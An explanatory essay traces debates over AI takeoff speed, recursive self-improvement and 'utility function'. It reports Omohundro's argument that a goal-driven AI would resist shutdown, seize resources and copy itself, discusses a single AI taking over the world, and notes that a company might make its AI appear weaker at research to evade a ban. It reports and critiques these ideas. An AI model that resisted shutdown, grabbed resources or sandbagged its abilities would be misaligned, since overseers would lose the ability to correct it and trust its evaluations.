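On 10 December 2008, in *What Core Argument?*, Hanson wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, but that there was "just not much there". He understood the argument to be that a single AI would go from being unimportant to being able to take over the world within about a week, a rise of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky had pointed to the many flaws in human thinking as evidence that an AI could go well beyond it. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anyone how to make a car. This is a good objection to the claim that improvement would be easy, but the flaws are still evidence that improvement is possible.

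On 29 June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, they debated in person whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. The motion avoided the word "singularity". Yudkowsky said the word's meaning had changed so much that his Singularity Institute should have called itself the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson called this a win, in quotation marks, and noted that contrarians usually win such debates.

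By then Hanson and Yudkowsky were disputing a new pair of words. Yudkowsky attributed the power of a mind mainly to its "architecture", and Hanson mainly to its "content", the mass of particular things it knows and can do. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which is a good city because of thousands of small things, and argued that nobody would move to an empty desert for a better street plan. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function.

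This dispute was partly verbal. Hanson admitted during the debate that he would call most of what might make a brain more powerful "content" and that Yudkowsky might call it "architecture". Even without those words, they disagreed about how many separate discoveries stood between existing programs and a mind that could outlearn the world. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major insights were missing, while Hanson expected a very large number of small ones. If Yudkowsky was right, one team might find the last few before anyone else, which is much harder to imagine if a million small insights are missing.

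In a summary published in Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2013 book, Kaj Sotala placed the value of "optimization power" as a concept near the centre of the dispute. He also found a weakness in the concept. Yudkowsky held that evolution searches cumulatively and star formation does not, because a star that burns brighter has no effect on the next star. Sotala noted that star formation could also be called cumulative, since stars form from matter that earlier processes have gathered.

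### What they expected to happen

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about what was possible. A member of the Jane Street audience asked whether someone could take over the world with a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future. Hanson had no doubt that they could, and when Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked whether an object that size would be enough, Hanson said "Probably". But Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. Their more detailed predictions differed in three ways, and were definite enough that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later used the debate to compare their track records.

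1. They differed on speed, though less than it seemed. At Hanson's doubling time of a week to a month, the world economy would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in between fifteen months and five and a half years. Yudkowsky thought that a week was too short for the whole process, allowed some years for the early part, and said that his argument would survive a takeoff lasting two years. He did not expect the economy to speed up first, however. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. That would not be a singularity in Hanson's sense, because the statistics would never record faster growth.

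2. They differed on how much AI systems could share. Hanson expected an industry with common standards, like the one that supplies cars with matching parts, roads and filling stations. A machine that improved itself alone would have to outdo everyone who was trading improvements. Yudkowsky observed that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and used little of what other projects' systems had learned, so they resembled species, which don't exchange genes. He expected the first successful AI to get the knowledge it lacked from the internet.

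3. They differed most on how local the takeoff would be. Hanson estimated that invading farmers supplied only 20–50% of the later population in the places he had figures for, because the locals copied them, and that the lead from starting the Industrial Revolution was smaller still. He expected AI techniques to leak in the same way. Yudkowsky expected one project to cross a threshold, as humans had and chimpanzees had not, and then to pull away from everyone else.

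Hanson accepted that a threshold could produce a local takeoff in one case, a computer model of a scanned human brain. Such a model doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as the person. If computers were already cheap when the first model worked, its owners could quickly run many copies. Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive then. But he was no longer arguing from farming or industry. He was arguing about the price of computers, and people can settle that disagreement by checking the price.

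## From "recursive self-improvement" to growth equations

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would either stall or explode, but he gave no figure for how much each improvement would help with the next. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts it, a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". Over the next eighteen years a philosopher, Yudkowsky himself and then several groups of economists tried to supply one. Their equations give definite answers, but these depend on numbers that nobody has measured well.

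### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned I. J. Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines into a proof by induction. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves by some margin. It is also a better designer, so it can build a machine that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and that machine can do the same. After enough rounds, some machine is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

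The argument depends on what Chalmers called the **proportionality thesis**, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. But Chalmers also described a sequence in which the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on. Every machine in that sequence still designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than those people. Good's loop is present in both cases, so we can't tell from the loop alone which to expect.

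Chalmers thought the thesis was perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. Returns might diminish, as in the second sequence, or intelligence might have an upper limit. More intelligent systems also might not be better designers.

He then restated the argument without the word "intelligence", much as his own method for verbal disputes recommends. The restated argument needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as doing science. If good programmers can write even better programmers, programming ability may explode. Whether scientific ability explodes too depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated in the machines concerned. Using the single word "intelligence" for both obscures this factual question.

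The thesis got little attention at first. Twenty-seven authors wrote commentaries on the paper for a journal's special issue, and in 2012 Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the thesis. Its name didn't help readers look it up, either. One LessWrong reader who searched for it online instead found a principle about giving the worst punishments for the worst crimes.

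### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The proportionality thesis compares each machine with the next but leaves out how long a generation takes. Yudkowsky added time in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 report that prompted the comment thread on NP-hardness. It identified the main issue as the **returns on cognitive reinvestment**, meaning how much ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself, by analogy with an investor's return on money. Yudkowsky sketched three possible answers, using the multiplication factor $k$ from the nuclear pile.

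A value of $k$ below 1 produces an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for it is that most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so a system's gains grow only as the logarithm of its work. An AI that invests a million units of work gains about 14. If it adds those 14 to the million and tries again, the result improves by about one part in a million. This version assumes that the AI invests its effort only once. If it keeps working every day, its ability continues to rise, though more and more slowly.

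If $k$ is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. The third possibility is an "intelligence explosion", in which $k$ is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly.

The word "quickly" matters here because of a detail that the 2008 story left out. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile were delayed, because they were released only when products of the fission broke down. The chain reaction could not sustain itself without these delayed neutrons, so the radiation took two minutes to double. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons had reached the same factor of 1.0006 by themselves, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, a software change that a system can use at once is like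 a prompt neutron, whereas an improvement that requires a new chip factory is like a delayed one. Two AIs could therefore have the same $k$ and take off at very different speeds.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know $k$ and presented the problem as open. He asked each side to write down its curve of returns and say which curves history had already ruled out. This was much better than arguing over whether AI was more like farming or a nuclear pile, but almost nobody had such a curve in 2013.

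### One equation and three kinds of growth

The simplest curve of this kind comes from the equation

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{a}$$

Here $I$ is the system's ability, $dI/dt$ is the rate at which it rises, and $c$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $a$ combines two opposing effects, since a more able system does better research but also has harder problems left to solve. Doubling the system's ability multiplies its rate of progress by $2^a$, which is about 1.4 if $a$ is ½, 2 if $a$ is 1, and about 2.8 if $a$ is 1½.

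Suppose that ability starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 0.5 a year.

| Exponent $a$ | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 12 | never |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 148 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1,024 | in 20 years |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 16 | – | in 4 years |

When $a$ is below 1, ability keeps rising but its percentage growth slows, as with the wheelbarrow whose speed was a tenth of the square root of its distance. When $a$ is 1, growth is exponential. When $a$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite. Real machines would reach physical limits first, so the equation would stop applying before that time had passed.

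After one year, the four systems in the table are hard to tell apart. Someone who measured ability with an error of 10% could not say which of them would explode, even though the outcomes after ten years range from 12 to infinity. This makes it very hard to estimate $a$ from a short run of data.

Whether there is a **fast takeoff** depends on $c$ as well as the exponent. If ability starts out rising at half a per cent a year and $a$ is 1.5, it takes four hundred years to become infinite. If $a$ is only 1 but ability doubles every week, it rises a thousandfold in ten weeks. Chalmers's 10% sequence has $a = 1$ if every generation takes equally long, and $a$ above 1 if more intelligent designers also finish sooner.

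Finally, the shape of growth depends on how ability is measured. Chalmers noted that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes a gain of the same number of points each year. So one person could call a machine's progress exponential and another could call it linear without disagreeing about the machine. A rise to infinity in finite time survives the change to a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm also goes to infinity on that date. But it disappears on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of research tasks an AI can do.

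### Takeoff measured in doublings of the economy

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoided the problem of measuring intelligence by measuring economic output instead. On his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so slow and fast takeoff differ in whether the economy goes through a period of very rapid growth before growing even faster.

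Christiano's definition changed the meaning of "slow". AI Impacts, a research project, compares it with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Under Christiano's definition, even growth that leads to a mathematical singularity can be a slow takeoff. For example, if an economy's doublings took four years, two years, one year, six months and so on, its output would go to infinity in eight years. The exponent in its growth equation would be 2.

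The term "slow takeoff" confused readers. A LessWrong post called *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* urged people to stop using it because others would predictably take it to mean that AI was further off. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* similarly points out that progress could be gradual and continuous but still fast and terrifying. Its example is Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years.

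The definition still identified a real dispute. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that if transforming the solar system within a few days counts as a doubling of output, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first. Christiano expected one, though according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He reasoned that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before one that is great at it, and that the mediocre one will already speed things up. Yudkowsky replied that there is always some earlier version, but it may come only hours before and have no comparable effect, just as the nuclear pile in Chicago was nearly critical an hour before it went critical but produced hardly any power.

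Yudkowsky also objected that output depends on what regulators allow as well as on what machines can do. If governments keep capable AI systems out of most industries, output might stay on trend while the systems improve rapidly. A fast takeoff by Christiano's definition could therefore follow years of steady laboratory progress that the four-year test would not detect.

### Right about its subject?

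By 2021 AI had advanced a great deal without rewriting itself, as companies trained ever larger neural networks with ever more computing power. In September of that year, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told Yudkowsky that his early writing about recursive self-improvement had "focused too much on a very powerful abstraction" and too little on how such abstractions become messier in the real world. Ngo expected substantial progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

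Yudkowsky accepted that he had made a mistake but described it differently. He had been trying to answer Hanson, and had picked the strongest and most interesting way AI could improve rapidly. He had overlooked the more boring possibility that someone could put 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem and get results. He thought this was a way of getting powerful AI without self-improvement, so it didn't show a flaw in the argument about self-improvement. Ngo said the difference seemed to him "mainly semantic". Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that making a wrong argument about the right subject is a different failure from making a correct argument about the wrong subject, and that the two have different lessons.

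The disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky can be stated without the words "abstraction" and "recursive self-improvement". Ngo thinks an AI that can do its own research will not improve nearly as steeply as Yudkowsky argued in 2008. Yudkowsky thinks it will, but that people found another way to make AI more capable before reaching that stage. Both views fit what had happened by 2021, but if Ngo is right, automating AI research will be fairly uneventful, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, the steep improvement is still to come. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the difference was not merely semantic.

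In the growth equation, companies that buy more chips raise ability from outside the loop. The 2008 argument was about the exponent, and outside gains are very little evidence about that. The success of large-scale training therefore does little to undermine the argument, but it doesn't support it either. Yudkowsky called the argument "unfalsified", which is fair, since nobody had yet been able to test it.

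But Ngo was right about the forecast. He pointed out that an argument about one route to powerful AI supports a forecast only if nothing else makes that route less relevant. Leaving this premise unstated, he said, turns a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect one. Yudkowsky answered "Sure" and added that one should learn to say such premises out loud.

He also said he had only ever claimed that self-improvement would carry AI much further once it was advanced enough, never that it would get AI to human-level generality. His earlier definition of a seed AI supports him, because in it "true recursive self-improvement" appears only after the AI has achieved significant understanding and general intelligence. The deep learning boom undermined the assumption that AI would still be a minor technology when recursive self-improvement began, but anyone who thought the boom refuted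 his definition had misread it.

### Models with parameters

From 2025, researchers described the self-improvement loop with parameters they could try to estimate. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether AI systems that could do all the research at an AI company could keep making faster progress on a fixed stock of computer chips, just by improving software.

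The answer turns on a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which software efficiency $A$ improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and a larger $\beta$ means that the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster. If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. Then $\dot{A}$ is proportional to $A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$, which is the simple growth equation with $a = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

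Researchers can estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, the ratio is about 1.6 and automation would lead to acceleration. But the ratio doesn't determine how fast progress would accelerate. A ratio of 1.5 could come from $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which makes $a$ equal to 1.1, or from $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.6$, which makes it 1.3. At the starting pace used in the table, the equation would reach infinity in twenty years in the first case and in less than seven in the second.

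Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They acknowledged that training a new system from scratch takes months and that experiments need a lot of computing power, but thought there were possible ways around both.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this into a forecast with four main parameters: the initial speed-up from putting the automated researchers to work, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Because of the third, growth reaches a ceiling instead of going to infinity. In Forethought's summary, such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A year of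 progress here means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from chips as well as software. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The 60% also includes explosions that take most of a year, whereas Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

The weakest assumption in these models may be that enough copies of an AI can substitute for a better one. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the benchmark model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers. That is hard to believe, so the paper separates efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing produces on the tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An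 AI could become a thousand times more efficient and still be unable to do the remaining tasks.

Other work added more loops. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software loop as only the classic case of three. A 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek gives a general condition for any number of loops, including economic ones in which AI earns money that pays for more AI. Loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. If both improve by 1%, both kinds of research speed up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

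### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR and eight other economists and researchers, tries to measure the current loop. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its calculation covers one pass through the loop.

1. A 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score of new models by about 0.065 points.
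2. If each point makes AI research 15% more productive, research effort rises by about 1%.
3. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort should in time bring about 1% more efficiency.

At 15% a point, each gain leads to another of the same size, and anything higher makes the acceleration self-sustaining. To estimate the actual figure, the paper starts from a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude models made them four times as productive. Scores had risen by 16 points since the first coding agents in early 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Each 1% gain in efficiency would then lead to a further gain of only about 0.6%, and the effect would die away.

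According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But the paper also suggests that the effect of each point has been growing, and 9% is an average over the whole period. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight all of it, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. It is therefore a reasonable best guess that the loop is still too weak, but changing one input could overturn that conclusion.

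Crossing the threshold would not guarantee that the acceleration lasts. If software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. And if two processes each use half of a company's computing, eliminating one's share only halves the total. The paper predicts "growth spurts" as AI speeds up some parts of its own development and is then limited by the rest. It also separates the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, much as Chalmers had separated programming from science. The narrow skills might take off first, and AI would then improve itself very rapidly while most people noticed little change at work.

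### Several meanings of one phrase

Equations have not produced a common vocabulary. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from about thirty publications since 1965 and found that most terms were coined once and never reused. Growth thresholds differ too. The economist William Nordhaus puts the Singularity at growth above 20% a year, while for Davidson "explosive growth" begins at 30%. Even the few shared terms vary in meaning. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an "intelligence explosion" means that ability goes to infinity in finite time, which is physically impossible. For Davidson and colleagues, it means a rapid increase in ability, which may be likely. Two people could therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen while expecting the same events.

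"Recursive self-improvement" has at least three meanings in current use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished two of them in June 2026. In his "maximalist" version, an AI system is "smart enough to autonomously design its own successor". In his "prosaic" version, AI laboratories start to see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. The term is also used more loosely for any technology that contributes to its own improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, for example, that better computer chips already power better tools for designing chips.

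Two statements from Google DeepMind in autumn 2026 show why this matters. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). In a November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

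Most of the apparent contradiction disappears without the phrase. Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps to build its successors, which the October report also described. Neither statement implies that an AI designed its successor alone. AI could even be a major factor while progress stays steady. If each year's advance takes twice as much research work as the last, and AI supplies all of the extra work, the pace will not change, but without AI it would have fallen by half.

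Some disagreement may remain, though. In October the company credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu was talking about the same gains, he and the company gave different causes for them. A new definition would not settle this, but DeepMind could do so by estimating how good its latest models would have been if its researchers had worked without AI.

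The choice of meaning also has consequences when a term is used in law. In September 2026, US Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*.

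If a ban on recursive self-improvement covered any AI that helps build a better one, every leading laboratory would already be violating it, since their models write much of their code. A ban on the prosaic version would depend on measuring a compounding speed-up, and a company might not know whether a model was legal until it had used it for months. Regulators would also have to choose a threshold, such as 7% or 15%. The maximalist version is the easiest to recognise, and banning it would not affect current practice, but a company could avoid the ban by having one employee approve each design.

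*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines AI research as "automatable" when AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not the company still employs any. A law that used this definition would close this loophole because it would apply based on what the AI can do, even if the company kept a person involved. Someone would still have to test the AI's research ability, and a company that wanted to stay legal would have a reason to make its AI look worse at research than it was.

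## What "utility function" was taken to mean

When people in these debates discussed what an AI would do, they usually talked about its **utility function**, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices maximize the expected number. A famous theorem gives the conditions under which an agent's choices fit such a function. The theorem doesn't imply that the function is stored anywhere, or that the agent has a purpose in any ordinary sense, but writers often cited it as if it did.

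### The theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a 70% chance of a week at the beach and a 30% chance of a week at home. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 100%. As Elliott Thornley sets it out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

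- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a ticket that might win X to an otherwise identical ticket that might win Y.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up a certain Y for X with a small enough risk of Z, but not if the risk of Z is too large.

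Suppose someone likes the beach best, a trip to the museums second and staying at home least. We can give the beach a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. We then ask them to imagine a gamble between the beach and home, and to say what chance of the beach would make it exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to the museums. If they say 70%, the museums get a utility of 0.7. We can now predict that they will choose the museums over an even chance of the beach or home, because that gamble has a utility of only 0.5.

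The theorem fixes these numbers only up to a choice of scale and zero point, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If $u$ describes someone's choices, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Multiplying by 100 and adding 20 gives 120 for the beach, 90 for the museums and 20 for home, without changing any choice. Squaring the original numbers would change a choice, because the museums would fall to 0.49, below the even gamble's 0.5.

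The theorem describes choices, however they are produced. A clerk who chooses holidays by following a printed list, without caring about any of them, satisfies the axioms if the list does. Nobody needs to have calculated an expected utility, and the clerk may have no numbers in mind.

### Four uses of the term

In the AI debates, "utility function" could mean a summary of consistent choices, as it does in the theorem, or a component that programmers write into a machine. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* uses the second sense when it discusses a future "goal architecture realized by a utility function", and it explicitly sets aside the reinforcement learners of its day, whose only goal was to maximize reward. If such a component exists, someone could in principle find it in the code, edit it or get it wrong, but none of that makes sense for a summary that an observer infers from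 the machine's choices.

In ethics, "utility" often means welfare, or how well someone's life is going, and utilitarians add it up across people. The theorem's utilities can't be added this way. If Ann and Bob each have utilities between 0 and 1, we can multiply all of Bob's by 100 without changing his choices, but his preferences would then count for far more than Ann's in the total. People also choose things that are bad for them, or good only for somebody else, so even one person's utilities don't necessarily measure that person's welfare.

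Finally, people used the term loosely to mean what something wants. "Its utility function is to make paperclips" usually meant only that the machine would try to make as many as possible.

Each use of "utility function" is reasonable on its own. It is a mistake, though, to argue from the theorem that a capable AI must have a utility function and then discuss how to write the correct one into its code, because this applies a result about one sense of the term to another.

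### A request for a counterexample

Readers argued about these meanings in September 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *My Naturalistic Awakening*. The post describes how Yudkowsky arrived at the concept of an optimization process while writing a science fiction story. He pictures a mind that takes in sensory information and sends out motor instructions, with a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. The utility function is clearly a component of this mind, and Yudkowsky writes that with the right one put in, the optimizer would steer the future anywhere.

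A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind worthy of the name maximizes a utility function, and that his own did not. He also saw no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become utility maximizers. He warned against building one just because it was mathematically simple to describe, since people with a new tool start to see uses for it everywhere.

Another commenter, Richard, asked Roko to "exhibit a mind that you believe is not a utility maximizer", because he had trouble imagining one. He thought even a human mind had a utility function, though it was too complicated for anyone to describe completely.

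Roko offered a toy universe with two states, A and B. He wrote that a program that outputs A and stops is a utility maximizer, since it fits a function that gives A the value 1 and B the value 0, but that a program that outputs A, then B, and repeats does not maximize anything. The reply was that a function that gives 1 to alternating between A and B, and 0 to everything else, fits the second program. Someone then wrote this function out as a formula. If the program's first output counts as time zero, the formula has A and B the wrong way round and gives the program the lowest possible score, but swapping the letters fixes that.

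Roko answered that he had meant functions of the *state* of the universe at one time. He agreed that if the function may depend on the whole history, "trivially every agent is a utility maximizer". A commenter called Carl asked who had ever proposed limiting it to single states. Pleasure takes time, so even someone who cares only about pleasure can't judge the universe by its state at a single moment.

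Roko and Richard could both be right about the looping program, because it maximizes a function of the history but not any function of the current state. On that point they disagreed only about what "utility function" meant. Roko's doubt about what self-modifying minds turn into was substantive, and the reply about alternating states didn't answer it. Yudkowsky repeated that humans are not expected utility maximizers, but added that "the insight is the insight".

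One commenter compared expected utility to folk psychology, because both break down when someone needs to understand an agent's inner workings. Another said this was like complaining that microeconomics breaks down at the level of cells. That is a fair defence of expected utility as a summary of an agent's choices. But Yudkowsky's post was about inner workings, so it was reasonable for his readers to ask about them.

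### The robot that turns in circles

Roko's concession applies to anything that moves. Take a robot whose left wheel is broken, so that it only turns in circles. Let $h^*$ be the complete history of what it does, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot achieves the highest possible utility. If it had driven into a wall and stayed there, we would have chosen a different $h^*$ and reached the same conclusion. Because we can reach this conclusion whatever the robot does, we can't use it to predict what the robot will do.

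The function is also useless as a description, because stating the preference takes as long as stating the behaviour. Yudkowsky made this point to Hanson about a mind that supposedly wanted one particular sequence of coin tosses. The shortest description of this robot is that its left wheel does not work, and adding a desire to go in circles only lengthens that description.

The claim that the robot has a utility function regains some content if we change the robot's surroundings. If somebody tries to put a box in its path, a robot whose goal really is to keep moving in circles should try to stop them, push the box away or go round it. The broken robot just bumps into it. Someone could still define a new function that gives 1 to "circles until there is a box, then bumping", and another for every further test, but only after seeing each result. Someone who had predicted from the start that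 the robot would clear its path would have been wrong.

### A circular trip

The best-known argument for expecting something more definite uses a **money pump**, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leave it worse off by its own standards. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an example in a March 2008 talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis.

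Suppose this person is in Chicago with $1,000 and would pay $100 for any move to a city they like better. They pay to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where they have $700 left. Their preferences haven't changed, so they set off again. After ten trips they are in New York with no money, although they could have stopped there after the first trip with $900. No utility function over cities fits these preferences, because it would have to give Memphis a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis.

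Omohundro built a forecast on this. In his talk *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he had already argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on economics.

1. An AI with a goal can benefit from improving its own software, because the improvement keeps paying off for as long as the AI exists.
2. A careless change could alter its goal, which would be a disaster by its present standards. It will therefore want to understand itself and to make its goal explicit.
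3. If it has several goals, such as winning at both chess and checkers, it needs a way to weigh them against each other.
4. Unless it acts as though it maximizes expected utility, it is open to exploitation, like the traveller.
5. Competitors in a market or in nature remove only the weaknesses that somebody is exploiting now. An AI that studies its own design can look for every possible weakness and remove them all, if that isn't too expensive.
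6. It therefore comes to behave as a rational economic agent, with an explicit utility function that it protects from change.

Omohundro thought that even a chess robot built this way would resist being unplugged, since it could win no more games once switched off, and would try to steal resources and copy itself to other machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

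He also listed exceptions to the rule that an AI would protect its utility function. An AI might delete parts it never expected to need if storing them took up too many resources. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals so that they would believe its threats. These exceptions only make sense for a function stored in memory. The same is true of his advice about a robot that counts its wins. A robot whose utility is the number in the counter can simply increase that number without playing, so its utility should depend on the games it has actually won.

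The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 6. Even if an AI must *act* as though it maximized something, it does not have to contain an explicit function, any more than the clerk with the list does. Step 2 gives a separate, decent reason for making the goal explicit, but it assumes that the AI already has a goal and plans for its own future. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post, similarly objects that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. It also notes that some humans have no desire to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense.

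The qualification about expense in step 5 matters too. If a flaw that nobody is likely to find would lose an AI a dollar a year, and removing it would take a million dollars' worth of computing, a sensible AI would leave it alone. We should expect pressure against the most expensive and most frequent mistakes. That is much weaker than convergence on perfect consistency, but it may be enough for some of Omohundro's conclusions, because an AI doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences to notice that it can't finish its work if somebody switches it off.

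Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human without resisting being turned off. This is little evidence against Omohundro, whose argument was about systems that can model how their actions affect the world and themselves. A program that considers only board positions has no representation of being turned off. But chess programs do show that a system can be very good at a task with a well-defined score for winning and losing without having the drives he described.

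### Hanson's economic agents

In December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the same model. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses were full of "opaque agents", black boxes that resembled humans but were cheaper and more numerous. His own argument was about what happens when someone opens the boxes and redesigns the brains inside.

Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that people normally accuse economists of the opposite. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, he said, economists assume that people live forever, know everything, make no mental mistakes and have stable, selfish, material desires. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists "can't usually tell if the agents in their models are AIs or human!" He suggested that a better model of AIs could let them make copies, save backups, run at different speeds, trade parts of minds and inspect each other's minds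 for honesty.

Hanson was right that the standard model is not specific to humans. A utility function that summarises choices applies to any consistent chooser, whatever it is made of. But his answer misses part of Yudkowsky's complaint. The model is this general because it leaves out the agent's internal workings, so it can't be used to predict how fast an agent will improve if it starts redesigning itself. Economists can add a rate of improvement, but they have to get it from somewhere else.

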